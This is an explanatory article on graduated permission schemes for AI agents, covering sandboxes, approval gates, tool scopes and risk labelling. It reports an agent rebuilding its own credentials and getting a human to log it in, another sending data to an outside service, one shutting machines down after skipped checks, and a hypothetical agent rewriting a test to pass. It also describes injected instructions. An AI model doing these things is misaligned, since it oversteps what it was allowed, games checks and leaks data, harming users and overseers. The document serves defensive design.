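# Graduated permissions for AI agents and the capability thresholds that trigger them

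## What is a graduated permission scheme?

A graduated permission scheme is a set of rules that determines what an AI agent may do on its own, according to the harm each action could cause. Harmless actions run immediately, riskier ones run in a confined environment or wait for approval, and the most dangerous are reserved for a human or prohibited. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability can lead to tighter permissions, and a record of good work can lead to looser ones. Most of today's examples are from coding assistants, but the ideas come from computer security and undersea robotics in the 1970s.

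### Agents, tool calls and gates

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs a program that acts on what the model writes. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or an email account. When the model writes a request to use a tool, called a tool call, the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next request.

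Several controls can sit between an agent's request to act and the action itself. One is the tool scope, the set of tools, arguments and resources that the agent may use. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent that writes documentation can edit files only in folders its designer has listed and has no command line. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent's actions can reach. An approval gate holds an action until a person, or an automated reviewer (a model that decides in the person's place), allows it. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describes the gate as a queue in which the agent proposes an action and a human approves, rejects or modifies it before anything happens. A standing rule allows, denies or requires approval for every later action of a given kind,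 so people don't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

OpenAI separates sandboxes from gates in the settings of Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can typically write only to the current project folder and has no network access. Under the "on-request" approval setting, it works freely within those limits and asks when it needs to go beyond them. The sandbox applies even when no one is paying attention, while the gate's effectiveness depends on the judgment of whoever responds to the request.

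Most commercial agents combine several of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found limits on scope in 16, approval during the run in 15 and written policies in 14. None relied on a model alone to judge safety, but by August Anthropic had made an automated reviewer the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

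### One task, four tiers

A developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test (a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer). The agent reads the test and the code behind it, edits the faulty file and runs the test again. The run stops because it needs a package, which is ready-made code published by someone else, so the agent tries to install one from the internet. Once the test passes, the agent could push its change to a shared branch, the version of the project that colleagues build on. It could then deploy the change to customers.

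A simple scheme might sort these steps into four named permission tiers. Each tier sets what the agent may do alone, what it needs approval to do, and what it may not do.

| Tier | Rule | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free | Runs at once | Reading the project's files |
| 2. Confined | Runs at once, inside the sandbox | Editing project files, running the test |
| 3. Gated | Waits for approval | Installing a package, pushing to the shared branch |
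| 4. Barred | The agent may not do it | Deploying to customers |

The tiers roughly follow the blast radius, which is how much damage an action can do if it goes wrong. A bad edit spoils one folder, which the developer can throw away, while a bad push affects colleagues' work. Running the test is in tier 2 because it executes whatever code the agent has just written. Reading is mostly harmless, but project folders sometimes contain passwords, and OpenAI lets Codex users make such files unreadable to the agent.

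Tier 4 concerns the agent's authority (what it is permitted to do) rather than its ability. An agent that knows the deployment command and runs it without permission is overreaching, which means acting beyond what the user authorised, whatever the motive. Reavis argues that a written ban on touching live systems means little if the agent still has access to them, so a barred tier needs technical enforcement, such as a sandbox that contains no deployment password.

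Real schemes draw the lines elsewhere, and the same step can be treated differently depending on the product's settings. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic lets the agent push to the ordinary branches of the project it is working in, including the main one. The automated reviewer judges a push to a branch with a name like "production" separately, and it blocks a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. An earlier version had a narrower default. A developer who wants the tier 3 rule above can add a standing rule that, according to Anthropic, always prompts a human.

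Some designs also differ in how many tiers they have or what the tiers apply to. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant agent with only two tiers. The agent uses its internal tools, such as its memory, without asking, but needs consent for each external call. Its designers judged that asking about everything would make the agent unusable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier between acting freely and needing approval, in which the agent goes ahead but notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* assigns tiers to agents instead of actions, so a reviewing agent can only read while a coordinating agent has unrestricted access to tools.

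### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on computers shared by many people, contains the classic statement of the security half of the idea. Its principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to honest programs as much as to hostile ones. It also shortens investigations of misused privileges, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

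Their airline example is already a graduated scheme. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights that agent handles. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management, which is in effect an approval gate.

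Two more of their principles bear on how the tiers should work. The first is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, so somebody complains, while a faulty rule that forbids tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an ordering for agents with a similar effect, in which deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and whatever neither covers goes to a human. In the running example, a command the developer never thought about would land in tier 3 by default.

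The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. An "always allow" rule reuses an earlier approval in the same way.

They also saw that permissions that can change are harder to control than fixed ones. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must also check whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may read it, and then who can change that permission. The same problem arose half a century later in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents run scientific computing jobs. Its agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Writes anywhere else in the home directory always need approval, because the agent's own configuration is stored there and a stray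 edit could alter its permissions. Submitting a job also always needs approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

### Levels of automation

Besides least privilege, which concerns access, the idea has another root in research on how to divide work between a person and a machine. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how the operator's role in controlling remote underwater vehicles depends on the degree of automation. Fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible, so the practical option was to let a computer act alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watched and stepped in. In one system under development at MIT, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, then start the whole sequence with one button. Another button stopped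 everything until the operator told the system to continue.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale of ten levels of automation became very influential. Critics objected that a single scale treats every gain in automation as an equal loss of human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can have a different level of automation for each kind.

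The coding agent shows why this helps. It can gather information (reading files), analyse it (working out why the test fails) and choose a fix with hardly any supervision, while the developer keeps control of installing, pushing and deploying. Permission tiers mostly govern these actions. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can place new demands on them. For example, a developer who no longer writes the fix may instead spend hours answering permission prompts.

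### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang applied this tradition to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to work without the user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role.

- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. Here the developer hunts for the bug while the agent suggests lines of code.
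- **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work. The developer might take the analysis and leave the edits to the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks for advice and preferences as it goes. The developer can comment on the plan or pause the work, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
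- **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Under the four-tier scheme, the developer is an approver for pushes and close to an observer for edits, so a single agent can sit at several levels at once. Reavis proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars, but leaves open whether an agent should have one level or a different one for each kind of action. For permissions, separate levels for each kind of action seem more natural, since harm varies more between reading a file and deploying it than between most pairs of agents.

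Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy does not follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have a great deal if its task is narrow, like a program that runs calculations in the background all day and can access only a calculator. So nobody has to loosen the rules of a permission scheme just because the model has improved.

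Measuring autonomy separately from capability is harder. Feng and colleagues suggest a test in which the agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more help each round until the agent reaches a target score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its autonomy level. But an agent might need help because its designer built it to ask, or because it isn't capable enough to finish the tasks alone. Evaluators can't tell which from the score alone, but they might be able to from a log of what the user did.

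### Thresholds that tighten and thresholds that widen

A capability threshold can prompt a change in an agent's permissions. It is a defined level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, which treat the ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research, as a marker of risk. They think a pass-or-fail test of this ability is too crude. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so once a user clicks "approve". The second fails a test of full autonomy, yet in practice the two are about equally risky.

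A reliability threshold, by contrast, is a level of demonstrated good performance at which the agent's permissions widen. For example, after 200 pushes without a fault, the developer might let the agent push to the shared branch without approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a looser version, in which the software starts approving web searches automatically if the user has always approved them. This is a record of the user's habits, and it shows that the agent is reliable only if the user actually checked the searches. Permissions can also narrow again if the agent's performance worsens. Reavis suggests requiring approval for every action again when an agent starts to behave oddly.

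The same gain in ability can count towards both thresholds. Suppose an agent breaks something in 4 of every 100 tasks, and each breakage takes an hour to repair, for a total of 4 hours. A better model breaks something in only 1 of every 100 tasks, but it attempts larger changes and gets into more systems, so that one breakage takes 10 hours to repair. Breakages are now a quarter as frequent, but total repair time is two and a half times as long. If a tighter sandbox had limited the damage to one hour of repair, the total would have fallen to 1 hour. In a case like this, it may be sensible for the agent to ask the developer about fewer edits, but with tighter restrictions on its access to the network and the live system.

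An agent's track record may not carry over when its model is replaced. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy and lapse whenever its model, tools or surroundings changed. By the same logic, 200 clean pushes by last year's model are weak evidence about its successor.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A person or model that checks an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions the check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

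Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless. A check stops 15 of the dangerous calls and misses 5, so its false-negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. It also blocks 49 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 49 out of 980, or 5%. A single accuracy figure is close to useless when dangerous actions are rare, because this check is correct on 946 of the 1,000 calls, while a check that let everything through would be correct on 980.

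The developer sees 64 blocked calls, 49 of which were harmless. A stricter check might miss only 1 dangerous call but block 196 harmless ones. That cuts the false-negative rate to 5% and raises the false-positive rate to 20%. Which check is better depends on what the dangerous calls can do. For edits in a sandbox, the first check is probably good enough. If any of the 20 dangerous calls could reach customers, the stricter check may be worth an extra 147 interruptions a week.

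## How do sandboxes and tool scopes limit an agent?

Sandboxes and tool scopes restrict an agent's actions regardless of what the model decides. If an agent's sandbox has no network connection, the agent can't upload a file, whether the attempt comes from a mistake, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or the user's own request. A ban written in the prompt can't guarantee this. However, agents finish fewer tasks under tight limits, and the limits don't stop harmful actions that fall within them.

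### Four tiers of isolation

When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program. The process can open files and network connections only through the operating system, which applies the sandbox's rules to each request. The same rules apply to any other process the command starts, so a command can't get around them by launching another program.

The settings of Codex and Claude Code fall into roughly four tiers.

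| Tier | What commands can change | Network | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | Off | The agent can find the bug but not fix it |
| Write inside the project | The project folder and temporary folders | Off | It can fix the bug and rerun the test, but not install the package |
| Restricted network | The same folders | Listed sites only | It can also install the package, if the package's site is on the list |
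| Full access | Anything the developer's account can change | Open | It can also deploy, if a deployment password is within reach |

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex has built-in profiles for read-only access, project writing and full access. A user gets the restricted-network tier by adding a list of sites to the project profile. Each folder or file can be set to "read", "write" or "deny". A rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path, and if two rules are for the same path, "deny" overrides "write" and "write" overrides "read". A developer can therefore make password files unreadable in a project that the agent can otherwise edit.

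A few folders stay read-only even inside a writable project. In Codex these include the folder that holds the agent's own settings. Anthropic protects similar files in Claude Code so that an agent can't loosen its own limits, which PegasusAI Studio also prevents. Ordinary allow rules don't lift the protection, which can be removed only by turning off file isolation altogether.

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a compartment whose only network connection is through a proxy. The proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, checks each site's name against the user's list of allowed sites, which starts empty. In Codex, a user who turns on network access without listing any sites gets unrestricted access.

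The proxy checks where data is going but, by default, doesn't inspect the data itself. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let files leak, since anyone can have an account there. File and network limits also depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's login keys, and one that can write anywhere could alter the system to get network access.

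Full access, which OpenAI labels "danger-full-access", removes the sandbox. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's configuration for its own use of Codex, which allows only the read-only and project-writing modes and requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox may restrict only some of what an agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, is off by default and applies only to shell commands, the text commands that an agent types to run programs. The agent's file-editing and web-fetching tools follow permission rules instead, and helper programs that connect the agent to outside services run with the developer's full access. Unless the developer restricts them, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords.

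Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen sandbox profile, whereas Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, although an administrator can make it exit instead. Codex's behaviour is closer to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

A wider boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine, goes around the whole agent program. A container has its own files and network settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program inside it is better isolated from the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes virtual machines as the strongest separation and says that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended runs. Even a virtual machine can't protect the project's code if the agent has permission to edit it,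 or keep a file secret if the agent can read it and has network access.

The files an agent edits also outlast the sandbox. A build script it changes today may run tomorrow on a colleague's computer without restrictions, so OpenAI advises users to treat writes to such scripts as sensitive.

### Why approval is a separate control

At an approval gate, a person or reviewer decides whether to allow a command before it starts, usually from its text. In a sandbox, the operating system limits the process while it runs. Suppose a developer approves `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests. Its effects depend on files that the agent has just edited. If one of those files contains a line that deletes the developer's home folder, only the sandbox can stop the deletion, because the developer has already approved the command.

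A sandbox that allows connections to the company's code server doesn't distinguish between a push to the agent's own branch and a push to the shared branch. A rule that asks before every `git push` lets the developer check which branch is the target. In Claude Code, such a rule still prompts the developer when the command runs inside the sandbox.

Because the controls are separate, users can combine them in different ways. For automated jobs, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests read-only access with approvals switched off, so the agent can't change anything and never stops to ask. It also suggests letting the agent edit project files but requiring approval for any command outside a small set known to be safe. Claude Code has a mode that approves shell commands automatically because the sandbox limits what they can do.

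The combination is weak where a command needs to leave the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the user's settings, a person or an automated reviewer decides whether to allow the retry, or Claude Code rejects it. In the most permissive mode, the retry runs without review. A standing rule can also let the retry run without anyone noticing. For example, a developer who has allowed all `curl` commands, which transfer data over the network, has also allowed them outside the sandbox. Administrators can disable these retries.

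### Tool lists and argument rules

A tool scope takes effect before a sandbox does, by limiting which requests the agent can make. The simplest scope is a fixed list of tools for each kind of agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* sets out five tiers.

| Tier | Intended work | Files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
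| Scribe | Documentation and similar writing | Read, and write in listed folders | No |
| Operations | Version control, automated builds, deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

When someone installs an agent, the software checks the agent's definition against its tier and blocks the installation if the definition exceeds what that tier allows. Every tier, including orchestrators, is also subject to a blocklist of shell commands based on past attacks on software suppliers. One entry blocks downloading a script from the internet and running it in the same step.

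The important distinction in this table is whether an agent has a shell. An agent that can run shell commands can copy, delete or send files without a dedicated tool, so the rest of its tool list is a weak limit unless the agent also runs in a sandbox. Enforcement also varies by product. Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside an agent's list, while Codex and several others do little or nothing with the list at this level and rely on their other controls.

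Few projects seem to declare such limits. A survey in the same work found permission boundaries in under 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories, compared with 33% of files that configure automated builds. The first figure is rough because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and on text matching that could easily miss others.

Finer rules cover a tool's arguments, the details supplied with each call. A rule might allow `git` in general but ask before `git push`. Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, enforces privilege rules on individual tool calls. According to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), its designers report that agents stayed about as useful. Argument rules for shell commands usually match text, so they can miss commands run indirectly. In Claude Code, for example, a pattern for `docker` commands doesn't match a script that runs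 `docker` internally.

Scopes can also be set for each task instead of each agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for each task was impractical with human employees, since nobody could reset their access for every job. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. This limits even highly capable agents, because they can't misuse passwords they never receive.

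Working out which permissions a task needs is difficult. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a direct test in which the agent does the same task twice, once with every permission requested in the project's rules and once with one permission removed, and the tester compares the finished work. The instruction that mentions the permission stays in place both times, because deleting it would also change the task. A refused operation doesn't count as a failure if the agent reaches a correct result another way.

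### Hiding a tool until its conditions hold

A fixed list makes a risky tool available for the whole task, even if the agent needs it only at the end. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose showing the tool to the model only when certain facts are true. They describe every tool by a contract with six parts:

- *d*, a description of the tool
- *R*, the facts that must be true before the tool can run
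- *E*, the facts that become true once it has run
- *c*, the cost of using it
- *ρ*, its risk, which is low, medium or high
- *α*, the authorisation facts that must be true before the model may see it (none for a low-risk tool)

The state *s* is the set of facts established so far, and the goal *g* is the set of facts the user wants. The task is complete when *s* contains everything in *g*. Before each step, the software looks for the chain of tools from *s* to *g* with the lowest score:

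score = sum of costs + λ × sum of risk penalties

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. The operator chooses λ, which multiplies the penalty and so determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid risk. If each tool also adds 1 to the score, a two-step chain with one high-risk tool scores 2 + 4λ, while a four-step chain of low-risk tools scores 4. Once λ is above 0.5, the longer, safer chain has the lower score, so the software selects it.

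From the best chain, the software takes the set *F* of tools that can run next and shows the model only the set *V*:

V = {tools in F for which ρ is low, or every fact in α is already in s}

If no tools remain, the software shows the lowest-risk tool that could establish a missing authorisation. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tools and asks for outside help.

In the running example, the tool that pushes to the shared branch might have "change saved" as its *R*, "change on shared branch" as its *E* and a high *ρ*. Its *α* could contain "tests passed" and "push approved". The push tool isn't on the agent's menu while the agent is still editing. Once the test runner reports a pass, the first authorisation fact is in place and the agent gets a tool for requesting approval. The push tool appears after the developer clicks "approve". The deployment tool never appears, because nobody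 has given the agent a contract for it.

The sentence "The developer has already approved this push" in the new package's documentation would have no effect, because only trusted sources can set an authorisation fact, and text that the agent reads isn't a trusted source. Iyer and Babu show that the protection fails if outside text can set these facts.

The tests used simulated email, calendar and file tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They included 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a risky tool looked useful before it was authorised. The agent was a simple program that followed every planted instruction if the tool named in the instruction was visible. It completed every task under each method in the table below.

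| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest chain, without the gate | 0.20 | 25% |
| Next on the best chain, with the gate (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

With λ at 0.5, the agent completed only 89% of the tasks. The software kept choosing short, risky chains, and the gate then withheld the tools they required. Seven real language models showed the same pattern as the test program. They carried out 25% of planted instructions without the gate and none with it, but used about 17% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the gate.

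The zeros follow almost by definition, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The experiment also found that the gate didn't interfere with legitimate work, at least in a simulation where every tool's effects are known in advance. The simulated authorisations were fairly weak, because reading an email could establish both "recipient confirmed" and "deletion approved". Iyer and Babu assume that these facts come from verified information or the user, but a real designer would have to build that check. A coding agent poses a further problem because it does so much of its work through the shell, and hiding the push tool achieves little if the agent can still run `git push`.

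### The cost in completed tasks

Restrictions also stop useful work, and *Permission Denied* measures how much. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, pairing each model with a program that carries out its tool calls. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, an unrestricted network and freedom to change any file. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to 205 sites commonly used by developers and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when an operation failed.

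Under the strictest policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, at 16.0%, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

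Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% under the open policy, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Most of that drop came with the removal of administrator rights, before the network and file limits applied.

The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Most of the extra cost came from workarounds. In a closer study of two tasks, with 100 runs under each policy, agents looked for substitute data or used source code to rebuild tools they couldn't install. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate held at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Under an *Aletheia*-style test, a permission would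 count as unnecessary if such a workaround succeeded, even at three times the cost.

Davidovich and colleagues also found that they could predict where the losses would occur by checking whether each task's model solution still worked under the strictest policy. For the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. For the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run the same check on its own typical jobs before it tightens a sandbox, and then allow the few sites or folders that matter most. Telling the agent about the limits at the start might also prevent some failed attempts, although the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

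### Moving the limits out of the agent's reach

Microsoft redesigned its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, after instructions and built-in checks failed to contain it. Two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal, describe the change in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). None of the incidents that prompted the redesign involved an attacker.

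In one early test, the agent's temporary credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later use. In another case, it needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it sent the picture to a free online text-recognition service. It also came across a customer's password during an investigation, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.

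The GitHub incident was possible because the agent's code and the program controlling the agent shared a file system. Microsoft now runs the controlling program separately and puts the agent's tools and any code it writes in a small virtual machine. There the agent can install packages and start programs freely, but it can't reach the system that sets its permissions. The network boundary blocks all destinations except those someone has allowed, which would have stopped the screenshot from leaving. Microsoft's *Security overview* says each tool call also starts a new process, which ends along with everything it launched.

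Passwords needed a different solution, because the agent has to log in to the same services that a thief could enter with a stolen password. Programs in the virtual machine therefore receive a stand-in that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the machine checks each outgoing request and swaps in the real credential. Each stand-in works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so an agent allowed to push to one branch can't use its stand-in to administer the repository. Claude Code has a similar option, in which commands receive a placeholder and the proxy sends the real value only to sites the user has listed. Stand-ins don't protect passwords that turn up in ordinary files, as the customer's did. For those, Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before they reach the model.

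When several people share an agent, someone with few permissions could get it to do something they couldn't do themselves. Microsoft ties the agent's available tools, memory and credentials to the person making the request, so the agent can have less authority than that person but never more.

This account describes one company's experience in detail but gives no figures for incidents before and after the change. The engineers also mention recent gaps, including one where the system blocked an action through one tool but still allowed it through another. The protection also depends on how a customer sets up the product. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Network integration* listed unrestricted network access as the default and recommended a private network for live systems, whereas the August article describes a boundary that blocks by default.

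### Permitted but wrong

None of these limits would have prevented a fourth incident. Microsoft had instructed an agent to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had the right credentials and used an ordinary route, so the request itself was within the limits. Microsoft now allows the agent to read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. The engineers call this safe but crude, because restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as shutting down one that customers depend on.

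A coding agent could go wrong without leaving the project folder. If asked to fix a failing test, it could rewrite the test to always pass instead of fixing the bug. The edit needs no network access or password and changes only a file the agent is allowed to change. A sandbox can confine the edit to one folder, but somebody has to read it to find out that the bug is still there.

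## How is an action given a risk level?

Microsoft's rule that a human must approve every change delays even harmless changes. With risk levels, only dangerous changes have to wait for approval. Some schemes assign a level to each tool, some assign one to each call, and some keep a running total of risk over a session or across a group of agents. Labelling tools takes little work but doesn't account for what the agent does with them. The other methods take more into account, but they depend on estimates that are hard to check.

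### What makes an action risky

Designers usually ask whether someone can undo an action and how widely it could cause harm. Many also consider whether it affects outsiders, how sensitive the data is and whether the user requested the action.

Reversibility is perhaps the easiest of these to write down in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks any tool call with no acceptable way to reverse it. For each tool that changes something, the gate's designers list the actions that can undo its effects. In tests with six airline agents, four scored higher on average with the gate. Anyone can inspect the lists, but they are written by hand and may contain mistakes.

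Sensitive data needs separate treatment because an agent that reads a bank statement doesn't change the account but can repeat the contents elsewhere. Messages to outsiders are similar, since a developer can delete a draft email but can't take back one that a customer has read.

A single risk level can obscure which property makes an action risky. The five-level scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) puts both access to sensitive data and lasting changes at level 3, even though a backup protects against bad changes and not against leaks.

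The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. `rm -rf build` deletes a folder of generated files, which the next build recreates, while `rm -rf ~` deletes the developer's home folder. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns one of its four levels to each tool call together with its arguments. Adding a private calendar event is at the second-lowest level, and moving a meeting and notifying everyone invited is one level higher. A bulk delete with a filter can get a lower level than one without. Even the full command may not be enough to determine the risk, because deleting a folder called `data` is harmless on a developer's spare copy and disastrous on the live server.

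According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), the automated reviewer in Codex rates actions as low, medium, high or critical. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user, while the reviewer always denies a critical action, even if the user asked for it. For example, a developer's clear request to delete an old database may be enough to authorise a high-risk deletion.

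### Labels for whole tools

The simplest method is to label each tool once and apply that label to every call. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and it has four such yes-or-no labels. They show whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with outside systems. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and connected to outside systems, which is a fail-safe default.

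However, the tool's supplier writes these labels and could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the standard, agent products are not supposed to rely on labels from untrusted suppliers. Many tools have no labels at all, and products differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

A language model could do the labelling instead. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Yan selected 120 of the tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people each labelled all 120 using the tools' names, descriptions and lists of inputs. They recorded what each tool does (such as read, send, spend or delete), which kinds of sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical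 world. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two properties, where 1 is perfect.

Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the tools from the same information. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and held out the other 100 for the test. A tool could have several action labels, and on the held-out tools the model's full set of action labels matched the human set 69.0% of the time. Its main action label matched 90.0% of the time, its data label 77.8% and its label for outside effects 86.9%.

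Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools.

| Method | All action labels match | Main action matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin categories | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model's 72.5% includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions, so 69.0% is the better estimate for new tools.

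The model's labels also sometimes changed between runs. Yan had it label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels varied for five of the difficult ones.

To test how these mistakes would affect a user's rules, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have left alone. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the 14% to 11% but raised the 4% to 7%. The model assigned high confidence to many of its wrong labels, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence cut-off.

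Ordinary tools might be easier to label than this deliberately hard set, but Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, which would probably make the results worse. The human labels also came from the descriptions, so even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a tool does what its supplier claims. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Yan's software labels a tool when the agent first finds it and never examines individual calls, so even better labels wouldn't account for a call's arguments. No single label suits the shell. If the label reflects the worst the shell can do, the developer has to approve every directory listing. If it reflects typical use, `rm -rf ~` runs without approval. Labels for whole tools therefore distinguish very few of a coding agent's actions by risk.

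### Judging each call

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer five set questions about each call, then uses a fixed list of rules to turn the answers into a decision. In the paper's main example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While checking Alice's transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send the money to Eve instead.

| Question | Refund to Bob | Transfer to Eve |
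|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear | Clear |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly | Directly |
| Does the request justify the details of the call? | Yes | No |
| **Decision** | **Allow** | **Deny** |

A label on the payment tool couldn't separate these two calls, because only the recipient differs.

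The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that fits. It denies a call if the user wanted no action, if the goal is unintelligible, or if the tool or its arguments don't match the request. It also denies high-risk calls when the request is ambiguous or the call is helpful but not necessary. It then allows any remaining call that is low-risk or that a clear request needs, and denies everything else. So a high-risk payment can go ahead without further approval if the user clearly asked for it.

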